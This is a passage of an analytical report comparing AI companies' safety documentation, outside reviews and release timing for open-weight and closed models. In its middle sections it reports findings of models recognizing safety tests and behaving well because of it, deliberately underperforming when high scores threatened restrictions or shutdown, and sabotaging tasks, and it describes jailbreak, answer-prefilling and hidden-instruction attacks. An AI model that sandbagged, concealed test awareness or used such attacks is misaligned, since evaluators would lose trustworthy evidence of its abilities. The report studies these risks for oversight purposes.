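Meta's case for Muse Glimmer combined its own chemical and biological tests, ratings inferred from Muse Spark, and a comparison with other open models. Meta does not report in the card that it altered any of the models it compared. The comparison would still hold after malicious training if all the models gained about equally from it, but Meta gives no evidence on this. Glimmer is also much easier to alter than Muse Spark Open. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's card, lists full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research" as needing 64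 GB of graphics memory to run. Fine-tuning usually takes more memory, but a small company can easily rent enough.

The case for testing Gemma 4 and Phi-4 is less clear. A full study like OpenAI's would be expensive, and probably excessive for a small Phi model. Removing the models' refusals and running existing biology and hacking tests would cost far less and show whether more testing was necessary. Gemma 4 should get at least these tests, because much of its technology comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which crossed Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity.

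The need for secrecy is not a convincing reason to publish nothing. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their study would help attackers and decided that a general description was safe enough to publish for the sake of transparency. Google, Meta and Microsoft could also publish a general description, or state that they ran no such test and explain why.

### Standards for testing open weights

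No agreed procedure exists yet for these tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that developers should test more than fine-tuning. Attackers can also steer a model by changing its internal signals while it runs, edit particular pieces of knowledge, or prune parts of the network. Researchers do not yet know which combination of methods gives the best estimate of the worst case. Until they do, two developers could both claim to have tested altered weights after doing very different amounts of work.

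Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower threshold for further evaluation of open models, because safeguards around a closed model can reduce some of the risk. Meta's framework instead keeps the same threshold and calls for training the model in dangerous skills (malicious fine-tuning) before testing it. This measures how much that particular model can improve, while a lower threshold takes fewer resources but relies on a guess about the size of the improvement. A developer could use a lower threshold to decide which small models need malicious fine-tuning.

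Tse and colleagues also ask developers to consider who might attack, where people will use the model and how well society could withstand the harm. OpenAI's study covers the attacker and the model's abilities in detail but hardly addresses where the model will be used or how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues set limits for loss of control in their framework, but they leave it off their list of risks that open release increases because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. If they are right, Muse Glimmer's lack of altered-weight tests for loss of control matters less than its lack of them for cybersecurity.

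Even a very thorough test of the altered model would miss some risks of open release. Attackers may be able to use open weights to find flaws in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Muse Spark Open is closely related to models that Meta keeps closed, so a jailbreak developed on a downloaded copy might also work on Meta's own service. Meta could check this before an open release by developing attacks on the open weights and trying them on its closed models.

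## Who outside the company checked the evidence

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft run most of the safety tests in their documents themselves, so readers have to trust that they chose suitable tests and reported the results fairly. Outside reviewers reduce the need for that trust, but they seem to have done much more pre-release work on the closed flagships than on the open-weight models. The main exception is gpt-oss, for which the evaluation non-profit METR reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

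### Three kinds of outside check

In a method review, outsiders examine how a company tests a model but do not test it themselves. They need drafts, details of the training data, sample transcripts and a chance to question the researchers. They can find a weak test or a missing experiment while the company still has time to fix the test or run the experiment, but they can't confirm the final scores.

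In pre-release testing, outsiders run their own tests on the model. Ordinary access is enough to measure refusals. Measuring dangerous abilities requires a version that does not refuse, and studying deception requires the model's chain of thought. Apollo Research (2026) calls access to the chain of thought a primary way to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Companies grant this access voluntarily. If a company plans to publish the weights, testers should also be able to fine-tune the model, since attackers will do so. The testers' results can confirm or contradict the company's own and can still affect the release decision.

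After a closed model is released, outside testers usually have only the access that any customer has, and the company can change the model before they finish. Testers of a released open-weight model can run any test their hardware allows, but their results come too late to influence its release.

The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a benchmark that the university's researchers developed with the company Scale AI. Meta's own scientists ran the tests, so this was not outside testing, even though outsiders built the benchmark. Meta controlled the settings and decided which results to publish.

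### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI sent METR an early draft of its study, along with a description of the training data and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR and the other outside reviewers then met the researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice, so METR could influence the study. METR did not test the model as part of this review.

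The review was limited to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and concerned either additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. These limits were practical for a company close to a release, but they probably ruled out a trial with novices, which would have given the most direct evidence of whether the model reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

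METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as high-urgency. The table gives its own count of what OpenAI implemented.

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

These add up to eight, while OpenAI counts nine. The ninth may be a request for clear risk criteria, which METR considers only partially addressed.

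Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in laboratory procedures. A model's rating could depend heavily on this test because it was the only one of four biology tests in which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for additional checks on it, and OpenAI fixed problems that had made an earlier version overestimate performance, then reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data more like ProtocolQA, made by having o3 insert errors into biology procedures.

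OpenAI adopted other high-urgency recommendations by describing the attacker's resources and reporting results for a copy of the model trained only to stop refusing. METR also recommended reporting how biology and cybersecurity scores changed with more computing power at test time. OpenAI did this for one test, and METR generously counted the recommendation as implemented.

Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11, according to the gpt-oss model card, which also explains some of the refusals. Reviewers recommended using stronger agent software in every test. OpenAI tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from extending it to the rest. Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA because some of its questions might contain errors, but OpenAI kept it because it provides an additional signal and other developers report it. Both decisions seem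 reasonable. OpenAI's decision to implement only two of METR's six recommendations for additional tests is more concerning, because a study can miss a dangerous ability that none of its tests measure.

### What METR could not verify

METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" in which it considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the question again after OpenAI published the study, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, set in advance. It did not give METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them.

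OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the altered model staying below the High threshold. A reviewer who doesn't know the exact threshold can check whether OpenAI measured the model's ability well, but not whether that ability was low enough. Exact thresholds could show attackers which skills matter most, which may be a good reason to keep them from the public but is a weaker reason to withhold them from a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. METR suggests that developers should regularly share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

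The study also excluded the realistic possibility that a biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the new weights. Someone else could then misuse them. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider this.

METR's account also needed OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to how the published study differed from an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The reference concerned the High thresholds, so readers lost some information about the main question METR had been unable to settle. METR did disclose the removal.

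### Outside testing of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft models

GPT-5 had more hands-on testing than gpt-oss. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports 26 evaluations of gpt-5-thinking's ability and tendency to take deceptive or covert actions. Apollo found that the model was deceptive in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests. METR also published an evaluation of GPT-5, after a similar review by OpenAI.

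According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also gave early access to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities, as well as its safeguards.

By early August 2026, Apollo Research had listed 16 pieces of work for companies' system cards, all on closed models: twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The focus on closed models is partly reasonable, since a capable flagship is better able to deceive people in damaging ways. But OpenAI's card for gpt-oss contains no deception tests, so even a few of the 26 evaluations would have filled a gap. In April 2025, Apollo Research had found that o3, whose training was similar to that of gpt-oss, sometimes sabotaged tasks or deliberately underperformed when this served its goals.

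Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the other models Apollo tested. According to Forkast, the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June 2026 under a voluntary framework that included access for safety testing before release. OpenAI released it on 9 July. Forkast also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a possible alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could make the new results more reliable, unless the model recognized tests without mentioning it.

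When Google announced Gemini 3, it said it had given UK AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Apollo's list contains no Gemini model, so readers can't use it to check Apollo's findings against Google's summary. It also matters when testers receive a model, and that date was disputed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemma 4, Google mentions only internal teams.

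Microsoft does not name the outside firms that tested MAI-Thinking-1 or the outside party that reviewed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Readers therefore can't look up their methods or ask them whether Microsoft summarized the findings accurately.

### Apollo Research's findings on Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states that Apollo Research recorded its highest rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark. It also reports that the model often called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo Research in its reasoning, and explicitly chose to behave well because it had recognized a safety test. This makes good results harder to trust, because the model might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

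Apollo also found sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, most often when it gave Muse Spark a goal to pursue at all costs and told it that a good test result would conflict with that goal. The model also underperformed when Apollo assigned no goal but described how the score would affect the model's release. In its own tests of chemical and biological knowledge, Meta told Muse Spark that high scores could lead to restrictions or shutdown. The model's scores fell significantly on two of six sets of questions, although the average drop across all six was at most about four percentage points.

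Meta then examined whether evaluation awareness changed Muse Spark's behaviour by comparing responses that mentioned a possible test with responses that did not. It found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, though its detailed analysis gives the figure as 3 of 10. The total of 20 apparently includes evaluations in which the model showed no awareness, so 3 of 10 better measures how often awareness made a difference when it occurred.

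In all three cases, the model did better when it mentioned a test. On AbstentionBench, which measures whether a model declines questions it cannot properly answer, Muse Spark was right 82% of the time when it mentioned a test and 57% when it did not. But it mentioned a test in only 100 of 1,178 cases, so its overall rate was about

(100 × 0.82 + 1,078 × 0.57) / 1,178 ≈ 59%

or two percentage points higher than in the cases where it did not mention a test. If these were the only cases of awareness, Meta's published score would be only slightly too favourable.

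That assumption is hard to check. Meta acknowledges that a model can act on its awareness without writing about it, and that other differences between the two groups of responses could explain the results. For instance, questions that look like tests may also be easier to answer correctly. In its chemical and biological tests, Meta found stated awareness at a rate of at most 2.1% on any test. That low rate supports its conclusion that awareness did not distort the results behind the release decision.

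### Irregular and the other Muse Spark testers

The security company Irregular tested Muse Spark with 27 private tasks, each covering a single step or skill in an attack. The model solved 19 of them at least once in 20 attempts. Irregular also built and ran CyScenarioBench, the ten simulated attacks that Muse Spark could not complete. Irregular used its own agent software for these tests. Meta repeated the challenges with different software and found no significant difference in performance, so a poor set-up is less likely to have caused the failures.

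*Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's separate account, includes information missing from Meta's tables. It reports that the model solved four of the six single tasks that Irregular rated hard or expert-level. Meta combines the single tasks with the full attacks and reports that the model solved only one of 12 hard challenges, so the two companies must have grouped the challenges differently. Irregular's figure makes it clearer that Muse Spark could help with difficult individual steps. Irregular still concludes that the model "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape", but says it could help a skilled operator with narrow tasks.

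Other outside testers concentrated on the safeguards:

- **Scale AI** tested resistance to seriously harmful requests on private questions. Muse Spark had a risk score of 20.3, where lower is better, and Meta AI in its thinking mode scored 24.0. Meta's product was therefore weaker than the model alone on this test, despite its additional safeguards.
- **HandshakeAI** spent about 149 hours looking for jailbreaks by hand. Nine of its 58 attempts against Meta AI worked. After Meta made changes, the testers returned to 34 approaches that had succeeded against earlier versions, and only two worked.
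- **Gray Swan** tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. They succeeded 6.7% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 1.2% or less for the three rival models.

HandshakeAI's work shows the value of testing a closed service before release, because Meta could fix the problems before most people used it. The results apply less well to Muse Spark Open. Writing the beginning of a model's answer can get it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Anyone running the open weights can do this, but Meta did not allow the testers to do it. Meta also excluded malicious fine-tuning from its whole assessment of Muse Spark because it assumed users had no access to the weights.

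Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open met Meta's own release criteria, but mentions no outside check. The open version appears to be a later model than the one Irregular tested, so Irregular's results probably underestimate its hacking ability.

Companies choose their testers, which could make a tester reluctant to publish bad news, but this doesn't always happen. Apollo prominently publicized Muse Spark's evaluation awareness and declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

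### Reviewers for each pair

In the table, "none identified" means that we found no named outside reviewer or published account of an outside review. People outside the company may still have tested the model.

| Model | Reviewer | Kind of check | Before or after release | Own published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (open) | METR | Method review | Before | Yes, with OpenAI's approval |
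| gpt-oss (open) | SecureBio | Biology tests with OpenAI and method review | Before | None identified |
| gpt-oss (open) | CAISI | Testing, as a comparison model | After | Yes |
| GPT-5 (closed) | METR, Apollo Research | Testing | Before | Yes; Apollo's is a summary |
| GPT-5 (closed) | CAISI, UK AISI | Testing | Before | None identified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Apollo Research | Testing | Before | Summary |
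| Gemma 4 (open) | Meta | Testing, as a comparison model | After | Yes, in the Muse Glimmer card |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode | Testing | Before | None identified |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | None identified | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | None identified | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark (closed) | Apollo Research, Irregular | Testing | Before | Yes; Apollo's is a summary |
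| Muse Spark (closed) | HandshakeAI | Testing | Before | None identified |
| Muse Spark (closed) | Scale AI | Testing | Not stated | Yes, on its leaderboard |
| Phi-4 (open) | None identified | – | – | – |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (closed) | Unnamed firms | Testing | Before | None identified |

gpt-oss is the only open-weight model that had a named outside reviewer before release. At all four companies, closed models had more outside review than open-weight ones, but the difference is smallest at Microsoft, which did not name the outside testers of its closed models.

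### Whether public access can replace prior review

Developers of open-weight models can make a partly valid argument that they need less prior review because anyone can examine the weights. An independent researcher needs no invitation, confidentiality agreement or approval to publish, whereas METR needed all three. The researcher can read the full chain of thought, remove the refusals and fine-tune the model. The weights also stay the same, so others can repeat the tests and apply methods developed after release.

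Governments and companies also test other developers' models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with gpt-oss, GPT-5 and two other American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Meta's biology tests of Gemma 4 provided scores that Google had left out of its own documents.

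OpenAI also launched a public red-teaming competition for gpt-oss-20b alongside the release, with $500,000 in prizes. This was a good way to attract testers a company might never think to hire.

The findings about DeepSeek and Gemma both came about four months after release. CAISI's results could help companies decide whether to use R1-0528, and Meta's could help them judge Gemma, but neither could affect the decision to publish the weights. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights, and the developers cannot recall those copies.

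Even with public access, nobody can find OpenAI's threshold for High by examining the weights of gpt-oss, or learn how Meta judged that Muse Spark Open was safe enough to release. Public access also doesn't ensure that anyone with the right skills will do the work. Biology tests need specialists, and a model as large as Muse Spark Open is expensive to retrain. A small Phi model may attract far fewer researchers than a popular flagship. Some useful findings, such as a reliable way to restore dangerous knowledge, are also risky to publish when the developer can't fix the problem.

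Post-release testing is useful alongside pre-release review but is a poor substitute for it, especially when the developer is unsure whether the model is near a dangerous threshold. METR's review of gpt-oss was limited, but it led to a corrected biology test and better training data while OpenAI could still have cancelled the release.

A stronger review would give a few outside testers the weights several weeks before release, along with the developer's risk thresholds. Developers usually have good reason to guard their weights, but a leak does less harm when they already plan to publish them. The testers would still need to keep the weights secure, because a leak would matter most if they found a serious danger and the developer decided not to release the model.

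## When the documents appeared, and which were missing

Open-weight models usually have a safety document of some kind on the day of release, because a card comes with the download. Closed models have a more mixed record. In 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for three weeks without a card, and OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. But a card published on release day may contain only basic facts, and fuller reports on open models have not come out any faster than those on closed ones.

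### The dates

In the table, the count starts on the day a company first offered the model to outsiders, so previews count as releases, including the private preview of MAI-Thinking-1, which only selected customers could use. This is stricter than Google's own way of counting. Before launching Muse Spark, Meta tested early versions on a small share of its users, with protections against chemical and biological misuse switched on. Meta gives no date for that trial, so the count for Muse Spark starts at the public launch. If a document is dated only by month, the table gives the range or the longest gap that the month allows.

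| Model | Release | First safety document | Days | Fuller report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (open) | December 2024 | Technical report, December 2024 | 30 or fewer | Same document | – |
| Gemma 3 (open) | 12 March 2025 | Card with the download | 0 | Technical report, March 2025 | 19 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 25 March 2025 | Six-page card, 16 April 2025 | 22 | Longer report, late June 2025 | About 90 |
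| Llama 4 (open) | 5 April 2025 | Card with the download | 0 | None identified | – |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – | None | – |
| gpt-oss (open) | 5 August 2025 | Model card | 0 | Same document | – |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 7 August 2025 | System card | 0 | Same document | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November 2025 | Model card | 0 | Report on severe risks, November 2025 | 12 or fewer |
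| Gemma 4 (open) | 2 April 2026 | Card with the download | 0 | Technical report, July 2026 | 90–120 |
| Muse Spark (closed) | 8 April 2026 | Safety report, by 19 April 2026 | 11 or fewer | Same document | – |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (closed) | June 2026 | Technical report, June 2026 | 29 or fewer | Same document | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | 9 July 2026 | Evaluation report | 0 | Same document | – |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | 10 August 2026 | Card with the download | 0 | None identified | – |
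| Muse Spark Open (open) | 15 October 2026 | Card with the download | 0 | Promised "soon" at launch | Over 0 |

The date on a document may be later than the day it first appeared. Google DeepMind lists only the latest date for each of its model cards. Seven of the older Gemma cards share the date 25 February 2025, although the first two generations of Gemma came out in 2024. The Gemma 3 card is dated 14 August 2025, 155 days after the model's release, because Google updated an existing card. The list alone could wrongly suggest that Gemma 3 had no card until then.

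### Whether Muse Spark's report was 20 days late

Meta probably first published its Muse Spark safety report before the date on the current copy. That copy is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch, which Fortune covered on 8 April. But Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released a 158-page safety report the week before. The copy dated 28 April also has 158 pages, so it probably replaced an earlier version of the same length. That version would have come out between 13 and 19 April, 5 to 11 days after the launch.

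The report may have come out even sooner. In a post dated 8 April, Meta presented it as part of what it was publishing that day, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the launch announcement, refers readers to it for full results. However, Meta could have edited these posts later, so what Williams wrote at the time is probably better evidence. The contents page of the 28 April version lists no change log, so it is hard to tell what Meta revised.

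Meta took longer to document Contemplating, the mode that coordinates several copies of Muse Spark. It announced the mode at the April launch and said the rollout would be gradual. Meta dated the separate safety report 3 June, 56 days later. Users with early access probably had the mode before they could read the report.

By July, Meta seems to have been able to finish a full report in time for a release. Its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day Fortune (2026) covered the model's release.

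### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published a model card. Google also had not answered their questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had given UK AISI access to earlier Gemini models.

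Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and took it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He was especially concerned that it left out results, such as those from red-teaming.

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report two possible explanations for the missing safety results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had access. The first would be worse, because the public would have been using a model whose risks Google did not yet understand. Google's plan to publish a longer technical report with the final version fits the second better. So does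 its statement about testing before release, though that doesn't show the tests were complete.

Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston feared that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The fear proved only partly justified. Google DeepMind lists separate cards for two later members of the family, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though a model with its own card did not necessarily get its own severe-risk tests.

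The longer report appeared in late June, but the dispute continued. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on 29 August that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul in 2024. They objected to the card's late publication, its lack of detail about outside evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part in testing.

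The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. They also asked for a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and for the names of all outside testers with the exact dates of their work. That definition would have settled much of the disagreement, because the first card was three weeks late if deployment starts with a public preview, but Google could argue that it was early if deployment starts with the final version.

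Google denied breaking any commitment. In April it had called the suggestion "inaccurate", and in August it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

That reply did not include a date for UK AISI's work. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, but tests that started after the release could not have influenced the decision to release the preview. They could still have led Google to add filters or restrict access, since it ran the model on its own service.

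Read literally, the Seoul commitments call for public reporting but set no deadline, which gives Google a reasonable defence on timing. But under that reading, a company could meet the commitment months after a model had come into wide use, when the report would be much less useful. Google was also promoting the preview as its most capable model, so it is hard to treat the preview as a minor trial.

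The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The companies had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all". Google could have met this promise in April with one sentence, even if no government had tested the model yet. It publicly confirmed UK AISI's involvement only after the lawmakers complained.

### GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

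This amounts to an inferred rating, although OpenAI did not present it as one. The inference has some support, because OpenAI published a safety report with the stronger models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, two days after it released GPT-4.1. If o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold in every area, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

The benchmarks OpenAI cited cover general ability, and a model that is weaker on many of them could still be stronger in a particular risk area. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the older model's safety results could not set an upper limit on GPT-4.1's risk. Kahn and Nolan concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the company's thresholds. Results for o3 are also weak evidence of how often GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests. A short document with refusal scores and a comparison with o3 in each risk area would have addressed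 most of these objections.

Four months later, OpenAI published a full card for gpt-oss and the results of malicious fine-tuning, even though that model was not at the frontier either and was close to o4-mini in capability. The most obvious reason is that its weights were public. OpenAI may also have been more careful because of the criticism over GPT-4.1 and an earlier lapse in 2025, when it published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launch.

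Meta published a card for Llama 4 when it released the models on 5 April 2025, but Nolan and Kahn reported complaints that the card was too short and lacked detail. Kahn and Nolan later found it similar in length and detail to Google's six-page card. According to Williams, Meta had announced the Llama 4 models as "our most advanced models yet", so it could not have used OpenAI's excuse.

Meta does not seem to have given a public reason for the short card. A Meta executive did deny an accusation that month that the company had trained its models on test questions, as Fortune recalled in 2026. Williams writes that Meta tuned particular versions of Llama 4 to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported those results, and released different versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". There is no evidence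 that Meta did this with its safety tests, but the episode gave readers good reason to want more detail than the card provided about which version Meta had tested for safety.

### Whether open models get their documents sooner

Six of the seven open models in the table had a model card on the day of release, and Phi-4's report came out in the same month. Of the seven closed models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark 1.1 had a safety document on release day, though the date for Muse Spark 1.1 comes from the report itself. Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1 may have had one too. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both from the spring of 2025, clearly did not, so the difference between open and closed models rests on those two cases.

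Developers have a practical reason to document open models better, because people who download a model need to know what the licence allows, how to format their requests and how much memory the model takes. Hugging Face and similar sites show this information in a card on the download page. If a developer forgot the card, confused users would soon get in touch, whereas chatbot users would probably never notice that one was missing.

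A model card can be very useful to developers and still contain almost no safety evidence. The cards for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer include scores for severe risks, while those for Gemma 4 and Llama 4 do not. All four appeared on the day of release, so a table of publication delays would list each at zero and not show this difference.

Among the fuller reports, however, Google's report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro came out within 12 days, while its technical report on Gemma 4 took at least 90. The documents' different purposes may explain part of that gap, since people can reasonably wait for an account of how Google built the model. But readers interested in safety gained little from the wait, because the Gemma 4 report added no safety scores.

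If the delay were counted until a company published numerical results from its own dangerous-capability tests, it would still be zero for gpt-oss and GPT-5. Gemma 4, Llama 4 and Phi-4 would join GPT-4.1 among the models that seem to have no such results, however promptly their first documents appeared. MAI-Thinking-1 would too, so this measure doesn't simply favour closed models.

### Why delay costs more for open weights

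When a safety report comes out late, the developer can still fix a closed model for everyone but can't change the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Those copies can add up quickly. The compressed versions of Muse Glimmer had more than 136,000 downloads in a month. If Meta had published the card 22 days late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of downloads before the card appeared would have been roughly

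136,000 × 22 / 30 ≈ 100,000

at a steady pace. The number of people would be smaller, because some download a model several times and automated systems also download models. But the period just after a release is often when interest is highest, so a steady pace could also be too low an assumption.

Delay also affects people with no bad intentions. Developers start fine-tuning an open model and building products on it as soon as they have the weights, and hosting companies have to decide which filters to add. If the report comes out a month later and describes a vulnerability to hidden instructions, some of those products will already be in use. Their developers may never see the report, or later corrections to a model card, because nothing obliges them to return to the download page.

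Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so even a report published the same day comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision. A developer could publish the card a week or two before the weights, so that specialists could point out a missing test or a weak argument. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, when it described its cyber assessment before launch, but the practice would be more valuable for open weights. The main drawback is that developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so they would have to freeze it earlier or repeat some tests. They might also be reluctant to show competitors what is coming, although a week's notice gives them little time to react.

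### The releases of late 2026

The releases of autumn 2026 don't seem to have led to a timing dispute as large as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. For instance, thezvi's complaints about Gemini 4 Argon were mostly about the content of Google's report. Google DeepMind's list shows that the Argon card was last updated on 13 October, 13 days after Google announced the model, but this doesn't show that the card was late. New laws may have made such disputes less likely. In California, a three-week gap like the one in 2025 could now be illegal for a model above the state's computing threshold.

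The most important open question about timing concerns the full report Meta promised for Muse Spark Open, for which its framework sets no firm deadline. Meta had apparently published a full report on release day for Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that, like the original Muse Spark, reached "high risk" before safeguards. If it could do this for a model it was able to withdraw, it should have been willing to hold back the open weights until the report was ready. Meta had no obvious safety reason to hurry, and users would have waited a few more weeks for access.

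In its April report on Muse Spark, Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a highly skilled group with extensive resources develop a biological weapon with new capabilities. Meta did assess whether the model could help people obtain or produce chemical and biological weapons comparable to known ones. It explained that people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, with no interface for outside software, and said it would do the full assessment when a future deployment called for it. Publishing the weights, which people have been able to download since 15 October, removes that restriction. Meta may have completed the assessment for one of the versions in between, and if so, it could say so in a sentence. Otherwise, the promised report is the natural place for it.

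## What independent scoring of the documents shows

Two independent indexes score AI companies on their safety or transparency. OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta in both, and neither index includes Microsoft. Both concentrate on each company's flagship model, so they cannot show whether a company documents its closed models better than its open-weight ones. STREAM, a reporting standard, is better suited to comparing an open model with a closed one because readers can apply it to a single document.

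### How the scores are made

University researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index by asking 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which still seems to be the newest. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into building the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

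Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies then saw their draft scores and had a week to make a first response. On average, they clarified or updated about 19 disclosures and gained almost ten points. The chance to raise their scores gives companies a reason to publish more, but it also makes scores depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the process.

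OpenAI, Google and Meta prepared their own reports for the researchers. Microsoft declined to take part. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons companies gave for declining, such as being too busy, but do not say which company gave which reason.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a 35-question survey, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and they could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area.

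The institute averaged these grades and kept the individual ones confidential. A published C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D. Companies could challenge a draft grade in the transparency index, but the institute's account of its own grading describes no such step.

### Results for the four companies

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
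| **Transparency index** | | | | |
| Model scored | o3 (closed) | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Llama 4 (open) | Declined |
| Total out of 100 | 35 | Between 39 and 46 | About 30 | – |
| **AI Safety Index** | | | | |
| Overall grade | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | Not covered |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | – |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | C- | – |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | D+ | – |

Google's range comes from its ranking between Amazon and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues give slightly inconsistent figures for Meta, so its total is approximate.

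The two indexes differ on how Google's work on risk compares with OpenAI's. In the transparency index, Gemini 2.5 met only one of the five risk indicators, while OpenAI's o3 met three. In the AI Safety Index, both companies received a C+ for risk assessment. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the AI Safety Index is more recent and Google published a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro between the two.

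Microsoft's absence leaves an important gap, because neither index puts a grade on its lack of published tests for chemical and biological capabilities.

### How data and compute can outweigh safety tests

A total score can hide large differences in what companies publish about safety. The next table converts some of Wan and colleagues' percentages back into numbers of indicators.

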